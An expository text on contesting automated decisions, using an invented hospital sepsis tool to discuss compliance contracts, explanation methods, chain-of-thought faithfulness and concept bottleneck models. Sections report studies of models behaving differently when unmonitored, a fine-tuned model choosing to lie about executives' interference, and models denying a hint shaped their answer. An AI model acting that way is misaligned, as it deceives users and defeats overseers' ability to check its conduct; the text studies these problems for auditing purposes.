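A hospital may not be able to inspect the design of a supplier's system or put an enforcer around the system, but it can record the inputs and outputs. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every contestable system come with a compliance contract, a formal statement of the constraints it must meet. Challenging a decision then means asking for a check on whether the system kept to the contract in that case.

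Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa's automated pricing, which raised fares by up to 30 per cent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority investigated and cleared the airline, but said that the use of an algorithm had no bearing on its decision. Aler Tubella and colleagues turn the authority's concerns into two norms. The airline must sell all the seats in a cheaper tier before offering a more expensive one, and the prices in a tier must stay within 30 per cent of their average for the same route and day over the previous five years. Anyone with the sales records can check whether the airline met both norms without examining the pricing model. The result depends on the percentage set in the contract, and some of the same fares might have failed if it had been 20 per cent.

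For the invented sepsis tool, a short program could search the log for any score above 20 per cent that had no exception and no alert within a minute. If the log shows a score of 27 per cent at 02:30 and the alert at 02:33, the tool broke the rule, regardless of how its model works. To settle such a question months later, the hospital also needs a record of the relevant facts about the ward at the time, such as which patients were already being treated for sepsis. If the record of events is incomplete, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest rerunning the decision under a monitor, which can still reveal some violations.

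They also suggest that an organisation might check only contested decisions and accept penalties for any violations, because checking everything can be slow and expensive. That may be reasonable for air fares, but a penalty does not help a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed. The hospital should check every score, since a ward of 30 patients produces only 2,880 a day, which a computer can check in moments.

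Aler Tubella and colleagues want regulators to approve the contract, so that proof of compliance is enough to dismiss a complaint. This is a serious weakness if the complaint is about the rule itself. A family who argued that the threshold was too high would lose because the tool had applied it correctly.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) leaves more room for such complaints. It treats the organisation that uses the algorithm as part of the black box, and expects the organisation's representatives to justify a decision against agreed norms in an exchange of arguments. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's age might have to show that its policy requires customers to repay loans before they retire. The applicant can then dispute a fact, or argue that the bank chose the wrong norm or applied the right one incorrectly. This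 process can follow a complaint, or it can check each decision before approving it. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial with users.

Outside monitoring can show that an alert was late, but not why a patient scored only 14 per cent. Testers can learn a little more by changing one input, such as the patient's age, and recalculating the score. Somebody still has to examine the model to find out what to repair.

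### Whether a language model's advice can change with priorities

Language models are harder to check against rules, because their behaviour comes from training and their advice is free text. Researchers mostly test them by giving them cases and studying the answers. *Behavioural feasible set* reports such a test of whether advice changes, as required, when an organisation's legitimate priorities change.

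The experiment used 20 business decisions, each with two options. Option B fitted the values that AI developers say they train into their models, such as safety and honesty, and option A served the organisation's other aims. In one case, contamination in a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the model had to recommend either continuing production and monitoring the levels (A) or stopping production to find the source (B). Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording, and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition. A model's choice counted as a reversal if it chose B in at least half of its neutral answers but in fewer than half under pressure.

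The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after training to align it with its developer's aims. Before that training, Llama leaned towards B in 10 of the 20 cases, and pressure reversed its advice in 20 of 30 tests. Afterwards, it leaned towards B in 19 cases, and pressure reversed its advice in 5 of 57 tests. GPT and Claude chose B every time under neutral wording. Under pressure, GPT reversed its advice in 15 of 60 tests and Claude in 1 of 60, and neither reversed in cases about physical safety or honesty.

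The paper also derives a way to predict which recommendations will resist change. Let *p*₀ be the share of neutral answers that favour B. To bring that share down to one half, the model's answers must shift by at least

*d* = −½ ln(4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)).

Here *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is about 0.51 at *p*₀ = 0.90 and about 1.61 at 0.99, so the recommendation at 0.99 needs a shift about three times as large. For the aligned version of Llama, pressure reversed two of the four recommendations with the lowest values of *d* and none of the nine with the highest. This supports the prediction, though 19 cases are very few.

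A low rate of reversal is not necessarily a fault. The prospect of bankruptcy does not make contaminated food safer, and many people would want advice about the food to stay the same. Llama's flexibility before alignment may also have reflected weak preferences. In the cases where it favoured B, it chose B only 58 per cent of the time on average, so a small shift was enough to reverse its preference. Because the commercial models were small and the pressures were commercial, the results cannot show how a larger model would respond to a change in clinical priorities.

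The method is still useful if the hospital writes its own cases and decides in advance which answers should change. Suppose a language model advises the invented ward on which patient a doctor should see first. The advice should change if a patient chooses comfort care only, or if the committee changes the weight it gives to waiting time, but not if the prompt mentions that a patient's relative donates to the hospital. Testing both kinds of case would expose a model that never changes its advice as well as one that changes it under any pressure.

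In another experiment, both versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After alignment, it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. The rankings remained about as far from equal weighting as before, so alignment had replaced one set of priorities with another. A hospital that buys such a model should measure the model's priorities before relying on its advice.

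### Reasons that mention a norm

A language model can also give reasons for its advice, and reviewers could check whether those reasons reflect the right norms. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) studied how easily such reasons change. They gave three open models of 9 to 12 billion parameters a small amount of extra training on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, from a dataset that draws on online forums such as Reddit. They trained one variant of each model on the original rules and another on opposite versions written by a language model.

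They then tested each variant on 1,819 new examples, using other language models as judges. The original LLaMA model followed the reference norm in 91.5 per cent of its answers, and the variant trained on the opposite rules did so in 36.4 per cent. Training on the original rules did not help, as that variant followed the norm in 83.1 per cent of its answers.

The researchers also wrote dilemmas and read a sample of the answers themselves. In one dilemma, executives had interfered in a decision, and the model could reveal this or falsely state that an investigation had found nothing wrong. The LLaMA variant trained on the opposite rules chose the lie, citing confidentiality and the company's reputation. About 85 per cent of its sampled reasons were self-interested in this way. The original LLaMA gave such reasons just as often when its instructions encouraged them. When the instructions called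 for honesty and fairness, all three variants appealed to moral norms in every sampled answer. The extra training had less effect on Qwen, another of the models, which still gave mostly moral reasons.

These results mean that a hospital also has to check the model's instructions. If the supplier tests a model with one set of instructions and the hospital then adds a line about protecting its reputation, the test no longer covers the system in use.

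Nguyen and colleagues argue that auditors should treat a model's reasons as testimony that people can question, even if the reasons do not describe what produced the answer. This gives a challenger something definite to dispute, but, as the researchers recognise, a clear and consistent defence of a harmful action is harder to contest than a muddled one. Auditors should therefore judge the action against the norm before they read the reasons. They should also be cautious about using other models as judges, because the two judges in this study largely agreed on whether an action was correct but only weakly on whether it matched the rule the model had stated. The study's dilemmas came from only two basic situations, and the opposite rules were artificial and wordier than the originals, so part of the effect may come from their style.

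### Whether tests select for passing tests

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) raises a deeper objection to behavioural tests. Many language models learn norms through reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model to earn higher scores. Suppose one model always follows a norm, and another follows it only when it estimates that somebody will probably score its behaviour or act on it in some other way. If both behave identically whenever somebody scores them, they receive the same scores, and no training signal can distinguish them. An experiment to tell them apart seems impossible, because they could differ only when nobody scores their behaviour, and scoring it would remove that condition.

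Baum and colleagues describe how developers release a model, find failures, train those failures away and repeat. Each round removes only the violations that somebody detected, so they argue that the process selects for models in which no violations are detected, whether or not those models comply. They point to experiments in which models could often tell a test from real use, and in which some models behaved differently when they believed nobody was monitoring them. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and that many models showed no such difference.

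The argument's logic is sound, but the problem it describes arises only if some behaviour goes unscored and the model can detect when. The invented sepsis scorer can't, because it receives only a temperature, a heart rate and a few other readings. If the hospital replays real records in a test, those readings are the same as on the ward, so a fixed formula must give the same score. Selection can still mislead the hospital if the supplier keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same 200 test cases, because the results on those cases will improve more than the results on new patients. The hospital should keep some cases that the supplier never sees.

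A language model that reads whole patient records might detect that a test record is artificial. The hospital can avoid this problem by letting the model work normally and then choosing at random which of its answers to review. Nothing in an answer's context can then reveal whether somebody will check it, and the reviewed answers are a fair sample of all the answers. If reviewers check 300 of 30,000 summaries and find no violations, and they would have recognised any, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below 1 per cent. Baum and colleagues object to monitoring in the field because people learn only of serious harms that they can trace to the system. This objection applies much less to a random sample than to counts of reported incidents.

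Random review has limits. A rate just below 1 per cent would still mean nearly 300 bad summaries out of 30,000. Reviewers may also miss subtle violations, and if the supplier trains the model on their findings, the model may learn to produce the violations they miss. The argument is also much stronger for systems that act on their own, because they may be able to choose tools or channels that nobody records. An adviser whose only output is text on a logged screen has fewer ways to avoid review.

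Baum and colleagues propose making violations impossible by placing a fixed, verifiable guard outside the model. This resembles runtime enforcement, and it works for prohibitions that engineers can state exactly, such as a limit on the dose the system can recommend. They acknowledge that it doesn't work for norms that need interpretation, such as a ban on misleading emphasis. Using a trained model as the guard would bring back the original problem.

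### A bad rule that passes every check

The managers in the earlier invented example wanted alerts about care-home patients only at 40 per cent. If they write this as an exception to the 20 per cent rule, it conflicts with no other rule. Engineers can design a tool that follows it, an enforcer can suppress alerts for these patients between 20 and 40 per cent, and the log will contain no violations.

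The checks can expose such a rule only if it conflicts with something else the hospital has written down. A threshold of 40 per cent implies, by the formula for thresholds, that a missed case is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, but the committee's entry gives a ratio of four. The engineers could also enter as a concern any case in which a patient scores above 20 per cent, is not being treated for sepsis and has not chosen comfort care only, yet nobody gets an alert. LEGOS would then produce the example of a care-home patient with a score of 30 per cent. But managers who wrote both the rules and the concerns could leave this one out, so ward staff and patients' representatives should write concerns too.

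If the managers also persuaded the committee to record a ratio of 1.5 for care-home patients and drop the concern, the documents would be consistent with one another and with the tool. To challenge the ratio, somebody would then have to argue that a missed case of sepsis is as serious in a care-home patient as in anyone else.

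## Choosing explanations that give grounds for a challenge

A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong has to convince someone who was not at the bedside. Checked rules don't help her dispute a score of 26 per cent, because they determine only what happens once a score passes 20. She needs evidence about the score itself, and the supplier may offer an explanation of it. Before choosing an explanation method, the hospital should ask what a user could prove with the explanations it produces.

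Freiesleben and colleagues examine whether three common kinds of explanation give grounds for a challenge. They argue that even a sound explanation, read by someone with sound judgement, shows only that the model makes a mistake on some similar case. Their argument starts from what it means for a decision to be wrong.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Let *y* be 1 if a patient will develop sepsis within six hours, and 0 otherwise. The normatively correct decision is *y*, meaning that the tool should alert the nurse only if sepsis is coming, and always if it is. Nobody can know *y* in time, so the hospital relies on the patient's readings, *x*. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of sepsis among patients with those readings, and τ the alert threshold. The epistemically correct decision, the one the available knowledge supports, is to alert when *p*(*x*) > τ. The tool can only estimate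 this probability from the patient's record, which does not always contain the true readings. It alerts when its estimate is above τ.

An alert can meet one standard and fail the other. If 26 in every 100 patients with the asthmatic man's readings develop sepsis, the alert about him is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect because he has no infection. An alert can also be normatively correct but epistemically incorrect. For example, a faulty model might give a 30 per cent risk to a patient whose readings support only 10 per cent, and she might develop sepsis anyway.

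The term "normatively contestable" is misleading, because in this scheme it describes a decision that gets the facts wrong, judged by the decision maker's own aim. The aim itself is not in dispute, so a doctor who objects to the threshold, or a family who objects to the rule about care homes, has neither kind of complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such challenges to research on fairness, so their results apply to wrong facts, wrong inferences and missing information, but not to wrong rules.

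There are also two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the tool would decide wrongly about some patient whose readings are within a chosen small distance of this patient's. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if the probability it gives is wrong for some such patient, even if every decision nearby is right. When the recorded readings are correct, an epistemically wrong decision is always somewhere contestable, and a somewhere contestable decision always comes from a somewhere inaccurate model. Neither implication holds in reverse, which is why most explanations prove so little.

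### Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. For the invented tool, one might be "With a breathing rate of 21 instead of 24, there would have been no alert."

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's case and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the resulting scores. The weights show which inputs push the score up or down for cases similar to this patient's.

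An anchor is a short list of conditions that, when met, almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. If nearly every patient over 70 with a raised lactate gets an alert regardless of other readings, those two conditions are an anchor.

A user can compare each of these with what she knows. People expect near-identical cases to get the same decision, expect risk to rise steadily as a reading worsens, and regard certain facts as sufficient reason for a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues used a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants to produce examples that conflict with all three expectations. One of their models refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight, meaning that a larger request counted in the applicant's favour. An anchor showed that another model refused everyone who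 had certain kinds of current account and wanted a long loan, including some with enough savings to satisfy a sensible lender.

The applicant who was refused 1,344 has found an inconsistency, because the bank would approve a request for 1,382. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the bank is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving 1,382, in which case the refusal stands.

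An example slightly adapted from theirs shows the same thing for LIME. Each case has a single input *x* between 0 and 1, the true probability equals *x*, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* below the midpoint and 2 − 2*x* from there on, so it rises to 1 and then falls to 0. At *x* = 0.2, the model estimates 0.4 and correctly refuses, but at *x* = 0.26 it estimates 0.52 and wrongly approves. At *x* = 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the estimate falls as *x* rises, although the true probability rises. Yet the estimate of 0.8 and the true value of 0.6 both lead to approval, and the same holds for every case within 0.1.

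All this assumes that the user's expectation is correct, and it may not be. A lender can rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently. A nurse who expects the risk of sepsis to fall steadily as temperature falls would be mistaken, because an abnormally low temperature can also be a sign of sepsis.

An exception arises if the hospital has a sound written rule that certain normal readings are sufficient reason not to alert, and this patient meets its conditions. The alert then contradicts the rule directly, and the user does not need an anchor to prove it. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for anchors, by contrast, the person falls outside the rule. A written clinical rule can therefore be a stronger ground for a challenge than any of the three explanations, provided it has no exceptions.

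Errors in how a tool handles similar cases also matter more to a nurse than to a loan applicant. The applicant wants her own refusal reversed, and an error about somebody else does not help her, whereas the nurse will keep seeing patients with similar readings. If a counterfactual shows that the tool alerts at 21 breaths a minute but not at 24, with everything else equal, she can give the clinical safety team a good reason to examine the model, even though she cannot prove that today's alert is wrong.

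### Equally good models that disagree

Instead of these explanations, Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversing a decision. The least familiar comes from retraining the model. Engineers make many arbitrary choices when they build a model, such as the random numbers that start the training. If they retrain it with different choices, they get models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about individual patients. This disagreement is called predictive multiplicity, and the collection of models is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

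Suppose the supplier of the invented tool trains 100 such models, and for one patient 62 give an alert and 38 do not. The correct decision must be one or the other. If it is to alert, 38 models are wrong about her, and if it is to stay silent, 62 are. Either way, at least 38 of the 100 are wrong. In general, where *d* is the epistemically correct decision and *d̂* the decision of a model drawn at random from the process,

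P(*d̂* ≠ *d*) ≥ min{P(*d̂* = alert), P(*d̂* = no alert)}.

The estimate of the right-hand side is min{0.62, 0.38} = 0.38.

This figure means that at least 38 per cent of the models produced by the supplier's process are wrong about this patient, give or take about ten percentage points for a sample of 100. On average, the estimate errs on the low side. The proof assumes that her readings are correct and that the model in use is itself a random draw, so the supplier must have no good reason to think it better than the others. The supplier must also have sampled the 100 models without looking at her case.

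The figure of 0.38 is not the probability that the ward model's alert is wrong. The alert is wrong only if silence is correct, and the split among the models does not show whether it is. Nor is 0.38 the probability that she has no sepsis, because an alert is epistemically correct whenever the true risk is above 20 per cent. The majority may also be wrong. If all 100 models give no alert, the lower bound is zero, but they may all be wrong because they were trained on the same records, for example records that omit sepsis in patients with dementia.

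The hospital should also check how far apart the scores are. If all 100 lie between 19 and 21 per cent, the disagreement hardly matters. If a missed case counts as four false alarms, alerting at a true risk of 21 per cent reduces the expected harm by 0.21 × 4 − 0.79 = 0.05 of a false alarm, and alerting at 19 per cent increases it by the same amount. If the scores run from 5 to 60 per cent, the disagreement is serious, because an alert increases the expected harm by 0.75 of a false alarm at a true risk of 5 per cent and reduces it by two false alarms at 60 per cent.

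Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be told when models disagree in this way about their own case. Such disagreement is a fair reason to reopen a loan refusal. On a ward, it would be dangerous to cancel an alert because 38 out of 100 models did not raise it, but wide disagreement is a good reason for a nurse to examine the patient herself, whether or not there was an alert. This approach requires the supplier to train and maintain many models, each fit for use.

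### Wrong values and overlooked information

A wrong input value is easier to prove. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which lets a person run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If the nurse replaces the mistyped temperature of 39.8°C with the true 36.8°C, the score might fall from 24 to 15 per cent, and the tool's own calculation would show that the alert depended on the mistake. If the score fell only to 21 per cent, the alert would stand, though the record would still need correcting.

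The argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected readings. A hospital could hardly dispute that assumption without questioning the tool it relies on.

The remaining ground is information the model never received, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. They rank it highest because it brings the decision closer to the truth about the patient, and they base it on the principle that beliefs should rest on all available evidence. But no model exists for the missing fact, so the challenger has to argue how much it changes the decision.

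Bayes' rule shows how strong the pharmacist's evidence must be to bring the patient on beta blockers up to the threshold. The patient scored 14 per cent, which is odds of 14 to 86, or about 0.16, and the threshold of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25. If the score was right for the readings it used, the pharmacist has to show that, among patients with those readings, beta blockers are just over one and a half times as common in those who develop sepsis as in those who do not. A clinical safety team could assess this modest claim from past records.

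Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that, with ideal models, more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof treats both kinds of error as equal, which fits a threshold of 50 per cent, so it needs correcting for a tool like this one. Imagine 200 patients who all score 15 per cent, of whom 30 will develop sepsis. The tool issues no alerts and misses all 30. A new blood test then divides the patients into 100 at 25 per cent and 100 at 5 per cent. The tool now alerts staff to the first group, causing 75 false alarms, and misses 5 cases in the second. The number of errors rises from 30 to 80, but if a missed case counts four times as heavily as a false alarm, the harm falls from 120 units to 95. The result still holds if the hospital weights the errors by its own ratio instead of counting them equally.

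What-if access also makes explanations more useful. On the surgical ward where staff order a certain blood test for everyone, LIME might show that the pending order raised a patient's score. A nurse could then rerun the model without the order. If the score fell from 26 to 12 per cent, she could argue that the alert depended on the order, which is not evidence of infection on her ward because every patient there gets the test. LIME would have helped her choose which input to test, and the rerun and her knowledge of the ward would be the evidence for her challenge.

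### Whether a post hoc explanation is faithful

An explanation that misdescribes the model may lead the nurse to the wrong input. Even the modest result about LIME holds only if the weighted sum fits the model closely enough near the case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in nine cases out of ten, the user cannot tell which case it gets wrong.

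An explanation that closely matches a system's outputs may still be misleading. COMPAS is commercial software that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused the software of racial bias. Rudin objects that race was correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a formula that used race could imitate software that did not use it. LIME avoids this particular mistake if it alters only the inputs that the model receives.

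Explanations can also be too vague to test. Rudin gives the example of "saliency maps", which highlight the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A hospital can guard against this by also asking for an explanation of the opposite result. If the reasons given for an alert would equally support not raising one, they give no grounds for accepting or challenging it.

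Babic and colleagues object to LIME and to SHAP, a popular alternative that borrows a method for sharing costs. They illustrate that method with two friends sharing a taxi. If Alice books first, the fare is 10 dollars and adding Bob costs 10 more. If Bob books first, it is 15 and adding Alice costs 5. Averaged over both orders, Alice's share is 7.50 and Bob's is 12.50. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the passengers and the prediction as the fare. In their view, both methods give one way the inputs could have added up to the result, but do not show how the model reached it. LIME's formula also changes from person to person, because a straight line that fits a curve at one point does not fit it everywhere.

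They conclude that these methods are meant to give the actual reason behind a decision but provide a justification at most. Even that justification is doubtful, because a procedure for approximating a model has no connection with what is medically or morally relevant. If LIME attributes the 71-year-old woman's alert to her fast breathing and low blood pressure, the doctor can defend the alert only because both are among the hospital's criteria for suspected sepsis, which he could have cited without LIME.

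*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still improve users' working knowledge of a system, make clinicians and software more accurate together, and help clinicians to justify their decisions. Whether they do so in practice has to be tested with users. The reply is partly fair, because a LIME weight predicts which way the score will move if a reading changes, and anyone with what-if access can check that prediction. The problem is largely that such outputs are called explanations. Rudin suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. A screen that listed "readings that most affect scores like this one" would not overstate what LIME can show.

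### Readable models or validated accuracy

Rudin's own solution is to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes work and use models that people can read instead. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data organised into meaningful measurements. A model with three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted arrests in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also more prone to mistakes. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and produced much larger gains.

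The opposing view is that carefully tested accuracy is sufficient reason to use a system. Doctors have often accepted treatments on this basis, including paracetamol, whose mechanism is still not fully understood. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed a theory of how the disease spread, until trials proved it wrong. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is readable would lead to avoidable deaths, and hospitals should instead restrict each system to the task it was validated for and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

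Both sides draw on a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because doctors sent such patients straight to intensive care. Supporters of readable models see this as a dangerous error that they could find and correct. Their opponents answer that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs intensive care. That answer is correct, but to avoid that mistake, somebody first has to notice what the model has learned. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines. Such a model could do well in tests at the same hospital until the equipment changed.

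*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) addresses the charge that preferring readable systems is a "lethal prejudice". A draft of the paper argues that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have reason to take this into account. Suppose a black box correctly flags 80 of 100 sepsis cases and nurses act on 60 per cent of those alerts, while a readable model correctly flags 75 and nurses act on 80 per cent. The black box then leads to treatment in 48 cases and the readable model in 60. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.

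Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. This distinction matters for decision support, where a clinician can examine the patient before acting.

The dispute concerns only tasks where a readable model is less accurate, and suppliers rarely have to prove that their task is one of them. Rudin proposes banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable models perform on the same task. People who care only about accuracy should want that comparison too. The invented sepsis tool uses a short list of named measurements, the kind of data where Rudin expects little or no loss of accuracy from using a readable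 model.

Contestability alone does not settle the choice between a readable model and a black box. A black box can also be retrained, tested with what-if queries and given new information. But validation cannot resolve the nurse's question about one patient, and a readable model makes some grounds for a challenge much easier to find. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. They would see the omission at once in a readable model, although they could also find it in a plain list of the inputs.

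### A language model's stated reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model writes that one patient's rising lactate makes her the most urgent, then advises the ward's doctor to see her first. The doctor could easily mistake this text for a record of how the model reached its answer.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, gathers evidence that a model's written reasoning often leaves out the real cause of its answer. In one set of experiments, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed the answers, but the written reasoning gave other, plausible grounds. When researchers planted a hint to the correct answer, models often invented a derivation that led to it. In other cases, a model corrected an error before reaching its answer but left the error in the text. *Can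 We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Some of these models wrote that a question contained no hint, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answer.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than counterparts without reasoning training. The comparison used a single benchmark and one kind of hint, which appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user. These are early reasoning models, and the result may not hold for current ones.

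The findings also depend on how researchers test for faithfulness. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests devised by Lanham and colleagues, in which researchers ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer depends on the reasoning, a mistake should tend to change it and a rewording should not. But a model could pass these tests and still leave out something that mattered, because they check whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning, not whether that reasoning is complete. *Lie to Me* notes the same problem in work on "monitorability", where a model can seem faithful yet be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

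Researchers can also test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by removing the knowledge behind one step from the model itself and seeing whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, compares this kind of faithfulness with faithfulness to the written context and finds the two "related but asymmetric". A supplier that claims its model's reasoning is faithful should therefore say which test the model passed.

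The most useful test for a hospital comes from *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models for consistency. The test changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the new answer is the one that the reasoning implies. In the invented case, the safety team would set the patient's lactate to normal in the prompt and run the model several times, because its answers vary. If she still came first every time, lactate alone did not decide her ranking. The reasoning could still be true, because her low blood pressure might have been enough on its own. The team would therefore have to change both factors together.

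The team should also test factors that the reasoning did not mention. If the notes include a consultant's remark that the patient is "probably just anxious", deleting it should not move her from fifth place to first. If it does, the doctor has a strong ground for challenging the model, because a line of opinion outweighed her readings and the reasoning omitted it. To show that she is the most urgent patient, he still needs her readings and the ward's rule on priority, as he would with any other explanation.

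### Grading a method before relying on it

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* proposes TRUST, a scheme that grades interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence. The lowest tier requires an accurate model and a method that describes it faithfully and gives users information relevant to their task. At the second tier, independent experts review the method's output, preferably without knowing which examples are genuine and which are controls. The third tier requires the output to stay stable under small changes in the data and to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. At the fourth, researchers test the method on dozens of varied tasks, including some where they already know the right answer. At the top tier, someone acts on the method's findings, and the results confirm them.

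The paper rates four methods. Iterative random forests (iRF) find inputs that matter in combination, such as pairs of genes. CD-T traces which parts of a language model contribute to its output, and the paper considers its use on a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. SPEX finds groups of words that jointly affect a language model's answer. GCT generates a hypothesis about what a brain region responds to, then tests it by playing specially written stories to people in a scanner.

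| What the tier asks for | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, faithful and relevant method | Strong | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Expert review | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Stable output with a shared meaning | Strong | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Transfer to other tasks | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
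| Confirmation by new results | Strong | Not met | Not met | Strong |

Laboratory experiments give some support to iRF's top grade. In a study of an inherited heart disease, they confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that iRF had suggested. CD-T lost marks because the internal parts it identified correspond to steps of computation, and nobody has shown that clinicians can reliably translate those steps into medical reasons. Urologists did find the words it highlighted relevant to the diagnosis.

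These grades need independent confirmation. Bin Yu, one of the paper's two authors, helped to develop all four methods, and according to the paper, work on iRF inspired the scheme. GCT reaches the top tier with only partial marks on the four tiers below it, so a method can reach a high tier without fully meeting the lower ones. The scheme is more useful as a list of tests than as a ranking, and the paper does not grade LIME, Anchors or counterfactuals.

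The invented hospital could run most of these tests on LIME before showing it to staff. It could give doctors 40 explanations, half of them swapped between patients, and see whether they can pick out the swapped ones. If they cannot, the explanations contain nothing specific enough to dispute. It could also change a heart rate by one beat per minute and check that the main reason stays the same, then repeat this on a second ward. The hardest test, which would take months, is to check whether the faults staff find through the explanations are real and whether fixing them leads to fewer missed cases.

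## Building a model whose reasoning can be corrected

Suppose LIME leads the safety team to a real fault in the invented sepsis tool. Deleting the misleading reason from the explanation would not fix it, because the tool doesn't use LIME's weights to compute its score. Leofante and colleagues argue that a contestable system needs a method of redress as well as explanation, and note that the usual requirements for explainable systems leave redress out. The most direct way to provide it is to let people read and edit what the system uses to compute its answer, so that their edits change the answer.

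In the invented example of the printed table, a nurse who crosses out the point for a raised heart rate on one patient's sheet makes a local correction, which changes one case. If the hospital reprints the table without that point for patients with a heart condition, it makes a global correction, which changes the shared reasoning and so affects later cases too. But a three-line table cannot process a page of notes or weigh the reasons for and against a treatment, so researchers have looked for more capable designs that people can still correct.

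### Named concepts between the record and the score

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a few concepts that people have named, such as "confused" or "poor circulation", and then computes its decision from those estimates. Suppose a version of the sepsis tool built this way reads the nursing notes and rates the 71-year-old woman 0.9 out of 1 for "confused" because she did not answer questions. Her nurse knows that she had taken out her hearing aids, so he changes the rating to 0, and the tool recomputes the risk. The correction applies only to this patient, so the tool will misread the next patient who doesn't answer because their hearing aids are out.

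The design works less well if a rating carries more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage arises because the usual design doesn't force a rating to exclude unrelated information. The invented tool might learn to rate confused patients under 60 at 0.90 and older ones at 0.95. Both ratings mean "confused" to the nurse, but the second step can infer the patient's age group from the difference. If she changes the rating to 0, she unknowingly removes the information about age too. The paper proposes a training constraint that removes unrelated information from the ratings, and reports that corrections then work better than in the alternatives it tested.

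*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that some leakage is harmless and even necessary, because a list of named concepts rarely covers everything that matters. Some designs represent each concept by a long list of numbers instead of a single rating. When a user corrects a concept, the model swaps one list for another, and the extra information survives. The paper argues that such models can stay accurate and correctable, though it grants that the design does not guarantee that the leakage is harmless.

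Even otherwise harmless leakage is a problem in a hospital, because a nurse cannot challenge information that the screen does not show. With models of this second kind, the safety team could give two patients the same value for every concept. If their scores still differ, something outside the listed concepts is affecting them, and the team should try to identify it and add it to the list.

### Reasons for and against, with numbers

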